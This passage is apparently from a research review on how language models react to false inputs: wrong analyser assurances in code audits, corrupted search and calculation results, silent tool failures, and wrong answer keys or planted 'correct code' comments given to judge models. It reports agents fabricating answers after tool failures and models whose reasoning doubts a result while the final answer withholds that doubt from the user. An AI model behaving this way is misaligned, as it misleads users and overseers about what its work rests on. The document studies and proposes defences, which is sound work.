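The researchers first tried changing how the audit prompt presented the notes. The most successful change reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, so that "holds here" became "to verify: the tool reports". When the assurances were false, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the study set from 64% to 82%. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gained 11 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of strategies tried. Removing every assurance did not help, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

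The improvement from the rewording failed to replicate. On 66 vulnerable functions from a new set of 192 pairs, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.30). Answers changed from wrong to right on 10 functions and from right to wrong on 5.

Liu and Gao next tried moving the check into a separate call. In the version they chose, a first call compares each claim with the code and marks it confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditor then sees the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as unconfirmed, and a separate list of the refuted ones. On a development set of 237 pairs, this gained 13 points under false assurances. Withholding the refuted claims instead of listing them gained only 6.

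They fixed the method and hypotheses in advance, then ran the method once on 300 unseen pairs. For deepseek-chat, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and accuracy with relevant true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.13). With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus found fell by 5 percentage points, which was also not significant. The results are too imprecise to show that the repair works better for one model than for the other.

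The repair raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points, although false assurances had lowered it by only 6 points compared with true notes on these functions. The model therefore did better with the repair than with true notes and no repair, probably because a refuted assurance shows the auditor which check is missing from the code and where. The researchers had placed every false assurance at the site of a known vulnerability, so each refutation was a strong clue. Refuting a production analyser's mistakes would help less if many of them concerned harmless code.

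The repair also doubles the number of calls to the model. Another two-call strategy has the model audit the function without notes, then reconsider its verdict with them. On the development set, only this strategy made true notes useful, with a gain of 5 points, but it did little against false assurances.

### Choosing a prompt on the data used to judge it

Liu and Gao attribute the failed replication mainly to how they chose the rewording. They had tried four strategies on the study set, picked the best and estimated its benefit from the same functions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this inflates the estimate because some prompts happen to suit the sample, and choosing the highest-scoring prompt favours them.

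To estimate the inflation, suppose four independent rewordings have no real effect and each changes 17 of the 83 verdicts at random, as many as the successful rewording changed. The best of the four would still appear to gain about 5 points on average.

Selection therefore probably explains only part of the 18-point gain. The original p-value of 0.001 already allowed for the choice among four strategies. The new functions also had a wider range of flaws than the old ones and were up to 300 lines long instead of 150. With only 66 functions in the replication, even a 12-point gain could easily have missed significance, since a gain on 11 functions and a loss on 3 would give a p-value of 0.057.

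The rewording may therefore have a modest real benefit. Liu and Gao never compared it with the separate check on the same functions, so it is safer to conclude that the separate check passed a stricter test than that it works better.

Automatic prompt optimisation carries the same risk. Fox and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One optimised prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 others. For the separate check, Liu and Gao adopted the usual safeguard of developing prompts on one set and testing the final choice once on another.

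### Alarms from real analysers

Liu and Gao's functions were short and appeared without the code that calls them, which often determines whether a value is safe. Their analyser was purpose-built, and all its false notes could be refuted. A production tool's mistakes may be subtler. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and only two configurations used reasoning, at a low setting, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

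The finding that false alarms do little harm does not hold for every task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran a real analyser, Semgrep, while models wrote code. One of their three models was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which Liu and Gao also tested. Some tasks required a server to accept connections on all network addresses, which Semgrep flags as insecure. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting after the alert, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Checking the alert against the code would not have prevented this, because the alert described the code correctly and conflicted only with the task's requirements.

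A model that doubts an analyser's alarms can also dismiss true ones. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to filter an analyser's alarms on a benchmark of vulnerable programs. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%), sometimes because it inferred protections that did not exist.

A model can also find a real check and overestimate what it does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android audio driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked. The code rejects any count above 16 before a loop writes to a 16-element array. But the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, so −(2³² − 17) passes the check. The program then converts it to 32 bits, which turns it into 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array.

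Liu and Gao's false alarms could not expose a model's tendency to accept the first plausible check. They appeared only on repaired functions, where accepting that check would usually have led to the right verdict.

Li and colleagues tested several ways of filtering out false alarms on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. The methods that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs. Their own system, EVIDENT, has the model write a small test program around the suspect code, and a precise analyser then determines whether the error can occur there. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. Its overall accuracy was still 2.0 to 5.5 points lower than that of the methods that let GPT-5.5 decide, because they removed more false alarms. With only 40 bugs in the test, EVIDENT's result is compatible with a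 true miss rate as high as 9%.

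## Corrupted results from search, calculation and other tools

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, either could be wrong, because training data goes out of date and documents contain mistakes. How much weight the document deserves depends on its reliability, which the model usually has to estimate. Whichever source it follows, the model can report the contradiction to the user.

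In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, respond to false documents that contradict facts the models know. Besides the final answer, they checked whether the model pointed out the conflict, corrected the false claim, separated the document's statements from its own, and let the reader verify the claim. The models flagged the conflict in only about a third of multiple-choice answers. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question. The models themselves rated the plausibility, so experts might rank the documents differently.

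### Testing with true and false documents

Early experiments gave different results on whether models follow their memory or a document when the two conflict. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models in a 2021 experiment kept their own answers 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in the document. In a later experiment with fluently written false documents, models followed the document 96% of the time. The difference probably comes from the quality of the false evidence.

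*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answer in a relevant document by varying degrees. It multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) or absurdly (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface). It also included unaltered documents to test whether models accept true corrections.

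| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Used a true document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |

Claude Opus followed about half as many false documents as GPT-4o but accepted true corrections just as often, so a model can follow fewer false documents without rejecting more true corrections. Models followed a document less often when its error was larger or when they gave their own answer a higher probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate at which they followed documents fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

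Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a fix. The model answers with and without the document, and a program keeps the answer whose probability is higher relative to the usual range for answers of that kind. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of following false documents from 61% to about 21%, but raised the rate of rejecting true corrections from 4% to 17%. The test weights both cases equally. If true corrections were more than about three times as common as misleading documents, as they may well be with a good search engine, the fix would cause more of these errors than it prevented.

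Newer models are still misled by false inputs. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible false documents contradicted what it had learned in training.

### Fourteen models and three tools

The models in ClashEval received the document in the prompt. Yang and colleagues instead had 14 models call a search engine, a second model that summarised documents, or a program that ran code. They corrupted the results in the ways described earlier. The table gives average rates for the most plausible errors. The override rate covers only items a model answers correctly without the tool.

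| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Range of override rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21–76% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14–49% |
| Calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% | 5–60% |

Every model accepted false results from at least one of the three tools. Muse Glimmer almost never dropped a correct calculation, but it dropped 59% of its correct answers in the search test. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93% of the arithmetic problems on its own but replaced about half of those correct answers with the tool's wrong ones.

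Half of the corrupted numbers behind the calculation average had the wrong sign, which made them easy to spot. The models abandoned 51% of their correct answers when the corrupted number had the right sign and 16% when it had the wrong one. A real miscalculation that preserves the sign could therefore do more harm than the average corrupted number in the test.

Less plausible errors did less damage. In the search test, the override rate fell to 26.8% for invented names and absurd values, and to 6.6% for answers taken from unrelated questions. For calculations that were wrong by a factor of at least two, it fell from 33.5% to 22.7%. The drop was small for some models, such as GPT-5.4-nano, which abandoned 55% of its correct calculations, compared with 60% when the errors were smaller.

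Models adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly (77%) than for facts that never change (60%). On questions they could answer without search, the rates were almost the same (56% and 54%). All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without search, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a corrupted search. The overall difference therefore seems to come mostly from which questions the models could already answer, rather than from greater reliance on search where their training data was likely to be out of date.

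In the smaller search test, which had 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time and gave up 33 to 40% of their correct answers. The sample is too small to rank the models. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

A model can have a high override rate and still be using good judgement. In a test on long texts, seven models read another model's report and then answered multiple-choice questions. False reports replaced 92% of their correct answers. The models had not seen the texts, so they had nothing that could disprove a report. Without a report they answered only 40% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. With a true report they answered 99% correctly, so following the report was sensible.

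### When two tools are wrong

Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems that required looking up a literary fact, finding the matching number in a table and using it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models solved 98 to 99% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 20% when the search and calculation tools both returned plausible errors, and to 26% when the summary and calculation tools both did.

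Two independent risks would produce roughly this drop. With search, the models adopted 63% of the false facts and 53% of the false calculations. If those events were independent, about 18% of answers would contain neither error, which is close to the observed 20%. A pipeline with several moderately risky steps can therefore be very unreliable even if the errors are independent.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

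Models' reasoning often casts doubt on a false result that the final answer still reports. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in runs where the model adopted the error. For two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is visible, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of such calculation runs and included the correct value in 73% and 64% of them, but only 12 of the 528 final answers warned the user. In search, the same models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of runs, and one of 1,401 answers included a warning.

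Across all 14 models, 4.2% of answers containing false search or calculation results carried a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search runs, the figure was 1.5%. GPT and Gemini models mentioned conflicts less often than Qwen in most tests, but their providers release only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

These figures exclude the runs in which a doubt led the model to reject the error, so they don't show that doubts are useless. Reasoning helped the larger Qwen model overall. With reasoning, the model gave up 44% of its correct answers in search and 17% in calculation, compared with 66% and 34% without.

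The instructions may partly explain why models pass on calculations they doubt. The prompt told them to use the code tool, and they may have taken this to mean that they should report its result. When six models instead received the same wrong numbers as statements from the user, adoption fell from 40% to 2%, so these models could evidently reject most of the errors. But the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in the structure of the conversation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. In search, where models have to rely more on memory, presenting the results as the user's own findings made almost no difference.

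### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six models. The table gives the adoption rates for plausible errors.

| Extra instruction | Search | Summaries | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
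| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare results reduced adoption most in search and summaries, but it also made models reject some correct results. With tools that worked properly, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in search and 4.4 points in summaries. The instruction to verify left accuracy almost unchanged. Its benefit in search came mostly from two of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer. The test may underestimate this benefit because repeated calls returned the same error.

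Labels on search results had a modest effect. Adoption was 70.3% for results labeled low reliability and 74.9% for those labeled high reliability. Naming a source made little difference, with 72.4% adoption for Wikipedia and 72.0% for Reddit. A provider can use reliability labels only if it can tell which results are doubtful.

Further training did not stop models from adopting false results either. The most consistent method trained models on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that resisted a false result over the one that adopted it, but it lowered adoption by at most 4.7 points. Training on examples of successful answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by about 12 points, and adding examples of successful resistance still left the rate about 10 points higher than before training.

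The researchers also looked inside three models during calculations. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could tell correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even when the model accepted both. Getting the models to use this information well was much harder. When the researchers shifted the activity in the direction associated with corrupted results, adoption generally fell, but only one model also became clearly more accurate. At the strongest setting, all three became less accurate even when the tool was right.

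### Open and silent faults

A tool can fail silently by returning a plausible wrong value instead of an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent failures with explicit errors in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty trial, one tool call was set up to time out, fail because the tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed, or return a wrong value in the normal format. The wrong values included numbers changed by 20 to 60% and lists with an item missing. A judge model that wasn't told about the faults decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

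| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Successful call, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |

Agents complained about 58.8% of the silent faults, in which a tool returned a wrong value, but they also complained about 26.8% of calls that had worked. Some of their complaints about wrong values were therefore probably coincidental. If agents made unfounded complaints at the same rate on faulty calls, they noticed (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the silent faults. The same calculation gives 88% for the open faults.

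A check of the final state would have missed most of this difference. After a silent fault, 60% of trials ended in the same state as a run without faults, while two runs without faults matched each other 63% of the time. Kraishan's faults changed only the value the agent saw. An agent given the wrong account balance can leave the account unchanged and still give the user the wrong figure.

Instructing the agent to check whether every result was as expected did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two Claude models that received the instruction. Reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without reasoning, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The judge was given only the agent's statements after the call, so the reasoning models may have detected more problems than they reported.

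### Answers invented after a tool fails

When a tool fails, an agent can find another route, admit that it has no answer, or make one up. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often each happens. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. In 2,100 faulty runs, the agents reached the correct answer 45.6% of the time, failed honestly 37.1% of the time, and stated wrong or unsupported values as fact 17.3% of the time.

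The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

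The agent failed to notice that half of the numbers were missing, but it didn't invent any, so "fabrication" is a broad label for this mistake. In 91% of runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

A controlled comparison supports this explanation. At the same point in the same tasks, the tool returned partial data, an empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. Fabrication rates were 35.2%, 19.8% and 16.0%, respectively. The misleading partial data therefore raised the rate by about 19 percentage points compared with the message that the data was unavailable.

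The researchers also compared two ways of scoring the runs. In the first, two Claude models sorted 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as repeated attempts, drifting from the task and fabrication. The models agreed on 67%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the second, the same models compared the final answers with the correct ones and chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure. They agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. The second method is more consistent, though two models from the same company could share mistakes.

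Telling agents never to invent data reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

A stronger repair combined a second model with code that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. It raised correct answers to 56.3% and cut fabrication to 10.8%. With partial data, however, it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model ran only after an error message, which partial data did not produce, and the code could not detect that a total was wrong if it matched the incomplete rows.

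### Checking the tool and withholding its result

Further queries to the same tool can expose some silent faults. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 liver samples and an agent requests the number that came from women. If the service ignores the sex filter, it returns 120. A program can then request the number that did not come from women. The two counts should add up to 120, but if the service ignores the filter again, they add up to 240. The mismatch reveals an error even if the correct number of samples from women is unknown.

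In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built this check into SilentGuard, a system that controls an agent's tool calls. They tested 15 public research services and found that 11 mishandled at least one plausible mistake without reporting an error, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter, and that one returned a count 691 times too large.

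They then tested seven openly available models on counting tasks with silent faults. The table also gives the models' accuracy without a fault.

| What happens when the check fails | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
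| SilentGuard withholds the result | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without faults to 0.43 after a warning, but most still gave the number. Permission to say "cannot be determined" helped only when it came with a warning. With permission alone, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the agents had no evidence of a fault. Even with both, one model answered wrongly 59% of the time, so the researchers let the surrounding program decide.

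Protection also helped stronger models. Without it, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59 to 89% of faulty runs. A warning reduced the rate to 11% for one version, Sol, but left it at 63% for another, Luna. Withholding reduced it to 1.4% or less for all three.

### The cost of withholding

A check that gives false warnings can block sound results. In the tests on the seven models, a judge model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but also 13.9% of fault-free runs. Blocking everything it flagged left 6.1% of answers wrong in faulty runs and lowered accuracy in fault-free runs from 84.9% to 81.7%. On average, SilentGuard's own rule caused no such loss.

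SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by not giving an answer. In runs with faults, the agent said the count could not be determined 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% without SilentGuard to 2.4% with it. If a quarter of tasks had such a fault, an unprotected agent would give about 678 correct and 221 wrong answers per 1,000 tasks. With SilentGuard, it would give about 643 correct and 22 wrong answers, which is about 35 fewer correct and 200 fewer wrong.

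The check offers a worse trade-off between wrong answers avoided and correct answers lost when it faces faults it was not designed to catch. The researchers wrote six new kinds of fault after finalising their method and ran the checking program without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining errors came from faults that left the counts consistent with one another. For instance, if a service matches word stems instead of whole words in every query, the totals still add up.

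An alternative version tried to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the new faults, it gave more correct answers than SilentGuard (79 compared with 41) but also more wrong ones (102 compared with 53). It marked 49 of the wrong repairs as verified, so later steps in a pipeline could not rely on that label.

A simpler check can catch some silent faults. In tests on nine public services, Dip and colleagues gave the seven models documentation with one wrong filter name. Without protection, 89.8% of their answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and, unlike in the counting tests, raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Rejecting any parameter missing from the service's published list worked just as well on its own, with 21.0% wrong, because the rejection exposed the error and the agent could then correct it. The check could not catch a wrong filter written inside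 a free-text query, and most of the remaining errors came from services that take filters in this form.

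## Wrong answer keys given to a model that grades

A judge model often receives a question, a reference answer (the key) and a candidate answer, and marks the candidate correct or incorrect. In most of the tests described so far, the model should have resisted the false input, but a judge is usually instructed to mark by the key. A test with a wrong key can therefore show that a judge defers to the key too little, as well as too much.

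Wrong keys also arise by accident. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test question about the half-life of the muon, a short-lived particle. The question's author wrote 2.197 microseconds from memory, but that is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. Models also make mistakes when they write keys. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked 40 keys that GPT-4 had written for maths and reasoning questions in the MT-Bench benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One key gave an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3.

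### Four pairings of key and candidate

*Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on short factual questions from four public datasets. For each question, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers in full sentences, one matching each version of the key. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original key is Shere Khan and the swapped key is the actor Bing Russell.

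| Key | Candidate | Mark it should receive | Error if the judge gives the other mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | False positive |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | False negative |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | False positive |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | False negative |

Marking a candidate incorrect counts as flagging it, so a false positive is a rejected candidate that matches the key, and a false negative is an accepted candidate that contradicts it. A mark is treated as right only if it agrees with the key, even when the key is wrong.

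The two pairings with the original key are the matched control. Each wrong answer came from another, randomly chosen question with the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, GPT-4o gave the right mark 96.5% of the time with the original keys and about 59% with swapped ones. The table shows the percentage error rates of six judges with swapped keys. SciQ is a set of school science questions.

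| Judge | NQ-Open, false positives | NQ-Open, false negatives | SciQ, false positives | SciQ, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 8.3 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7 | 8.2 | 67.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 5.1 | 81.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 3.8 | 29.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

None of the six judges scored 100% in every column, as a judge would if it ignored the key and marked from accurate knowledge. GPT-4o mostly rejected both candidates, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and the model's own knowledge. On SciQ it rejected 86.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped key and 85.5% of those that contradicted it, so its marks had almost no relation to the key.

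The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B erred in the opposite direction, often accepting an answer that agreed with either the key or its own knowledge. Accuracy does not reveal this difference, since on SciQ with swapped keys Qwen3-4B gave the right mark 55% of the time without reasoning and 58% with it.

The study found no consistent benefit from model size and described the problem as a fundamental limitation of current judges. Its GPT-5 results count against that description, because swapped keys lowered the model's accuracy by at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

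### Evidence that judges fall back on their own knowledge

*Judging Against the Reference* attributes the errors to judges relying on their own knowledge instead of the key. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped keys was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, where a model's knowledge is likely to be weaker. The gap was also larger when the swapped key named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one.

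The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where asking for step-by-step reasoning had changed a correct mark to an incorrect one. In all 50, the model overrode the key with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it noted that the candidate's answer gave the same name as the key, then marked it incorrect because the answer should be Shere Khan. These cases show how a judge overrides a key, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because the researchers selected them for their errors.

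A more direct test used questions on which a judge had disagreed with the original key, and put the judge's own answer in the swapped key. The accuracy gap between the two keys almost disappeared, so judges can follow a swapped key that they believe. But if they simply preferred their own knowledge, they should have been less accurate with the original key, which contradicted them. They were not, perhaps because they held weaker beliefs about these questions.

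Accuracy also seems to fall more when the key looks absurd. In another version of the test, GPT-5 wrote plausible wrong answers, and the researchers kept only those that all 13 judges considered wrong. These keys still contradicted the judges' knowledge, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ-Open fell by only 13 points, compared with 37 for random answers. In the search tests, where resisting was correct, models also resisted implausible values more often than plausible ones.

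### Prompts that did not fix the problem

The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. In the most direct, they warned the model that the key might differ from its own knowledge and told it to mark only by the key. With random swaps, this reduced the accuracy gap from 37 to 23 points on NQ-Open and from 49 to 34 on SciQ. Adding worked examples with swapped keys made little difference.

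On SciQ, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps from 22 to 18 points but increased the gap for random swaps from 49 to 66. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned answers reduced the gap for plausible swaps further, to 12 points, but the gap for random swaps was still 65.

### Judges scored against the truth

Krumdick and colleagues instead tested how well a judge's marks agree with the truth. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Three analysts labelled each response using a carefully checked human-written key. The researchers dropped responses without a clear majority label, which left 1,036, and measured each judge's agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa.

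| Judge | Could the judge answer the question itself? | No key | Key written by the judge | Key written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

A correct key helped most on questions the judge could not answer. A key written by the judge helped much less on these questions, because it usually contained the judge's mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns of the same problem with judges that use their own answers as keys.

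Overall, the small Qwen model with human-written keys agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with its own keys (0.63 compared with 0.52). On a second task, in which judges chose the more correct of two responses, GPT-4o with its own keys scored higher than Qwen with human-written keys (0.64 compared with 0.56).

People made the wrong keys by editing correct ones to change the final answer while keeping a similar style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 with correct keys, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with wrong keys. Keys taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, so the false content caused the harm, not the extra text. Judges with wrong keys rejected correct responses at a very high rate. These rejections are false positives as this report uses the term, but Krumdick and colleagues call them false negatives because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict.

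Stronger judges still need keys for questions they cannot work out. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on grading 4,530 answers about solar cells, with keys calculated from 45,441 device records. The model's kappa was 0.98 with the key and 0.56 without it. Without the key, it rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. Giving it the passages that the answering system had retrieved, instead of the key, raised kappa only to 0.58, because a few passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of devices.

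Judges without answer keys can also err mainly by accepting too much. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that assessed feedback on students' faulty programs. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. When feedback was rejected if at least four judges objected, the largest error in a model's estimated quality was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 under a majority vote.

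### Do the two studies conflict?

*Judging Against the Reference* appears to show judges ignoring wrong keys, while *No Free Labels* appears to show judges following them. *No Free Labels* tells judges that the reference answer "is always correct", while the standard prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* calls it the "gold target" and does not mention possible errors. The scoring differs more than the instructions do. When a judge with a wrong key rejects a true answer, *Judging Against the Reference* counts a success in its swapped-key test, and *No Free Labels* counts an error.

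The judges behave similarly in that shared case. GPT-4o rejected 92% of the true answers on NQ-Open when the random key contradicted them, and the judges in *No Free Labels* also rejected most correct responses. *No Free Labels* largely lacks responses that match the wrong key, because a model would have to make the same mistake that the editor introduced. It therefore cannot distinguish a judge that follows the key from one that rejects everything once the key looks wrong. GPT-4o's results on the swapped keys suggest that the second behaviour does occur.

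Krumdick and colleagues observed GPT-4o overruling keys several times. In one case, the wrong key contained a mix-up between annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response, even though it had been told that the key was always right.

Newer models also follow false solutions when told to mark strictly by them. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. The false solutions were made by, for example, changing a sign or multiplying a number by ten. Without a solution, GPT-5.2's marks differed from human marks by an average of 13% of the available marks. The difference was 8% with the correct solution and 38% with a false one. Gemini 3 Pro was the least affected model,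 but its average difference still rose from 9% without a solution to 22% with a false one.

All five models ranked answers less well with a false solution than with none, so the study's description of their ranking as intact is too generous. GPT-5.2's rank correlation with human markers fell from 0.80 without a solution to 0.64 with a false one.

### False comments inside the answer

A false statement can also appear in the candidate answer, which the judge has not been instructed to trust. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five languages and added comments that did not change how the programs ran. The judges saw the task and the program, but no reference solution.

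A comment crediting an expert made GPT-4o accept incorrect code slightly more often, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points in four of the languages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was close to zero or reversed in most cases. This is much weaker than the effect of an author's reputation in some of the vulnerability tests.

The plain comment "correct code" had a larger effect. GPT-4o accepted 9 to 12 percentage points more of the incorrect programs and 5 to 8 points more of the correct ones, so the comment mostly made it less likely to flag code, whether or not the code was correct. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 20 to 25 points more of the incorrect programs. A comment describing a different task acted much like a wrong key, making GPT-4o reject 22 to 27 points more of the correct programs.

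To try to fix this, the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs. The "correct code" comment then raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 7 points instead of 12. But the model also became stricter in general, and without any added comment it accepted 64% of correct programs, down from 80%.

### Following the key, overriding it or reporting it

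A judge should follow a key that conflicts with its own answer if the key defines the right answer, as in a test about a fictional world, or records a fact that changed after the judge's training. If the key is only somebody's best attempt at the truth, whether the judge should follow it depends partly on how reliable the key is.

Mistakes that the judge and the answer key share count equally against both, so over many questions the judge's own answers are better than the keys only if the judge has the lower error rate. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and the judge errs independently on 10% of questions. The key is then right and the judge wrong on 9.7% of questions, and the reverse is true on 2.7%, so overriding the key at every disagreement would do more harm than good. On the 40 MT-Bench questions, GPT-4o answered 75% correctly and only 25 of the keys (62.5%) were correct, so its own answers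 were the better guide.

The choice of scoring can reverse a test's results. With random swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-5 gave the right mark 96% of the time when scored by the key, but would score 4% if scored by the truth. GPT-4o's score would fall from 59% to 41%. It does badly under either rule because it tends to reject both the true answer and the one that matches the wrong key. A test should therefore state whether the judge has to follow the key or the truth, and include both kinds of candidate.

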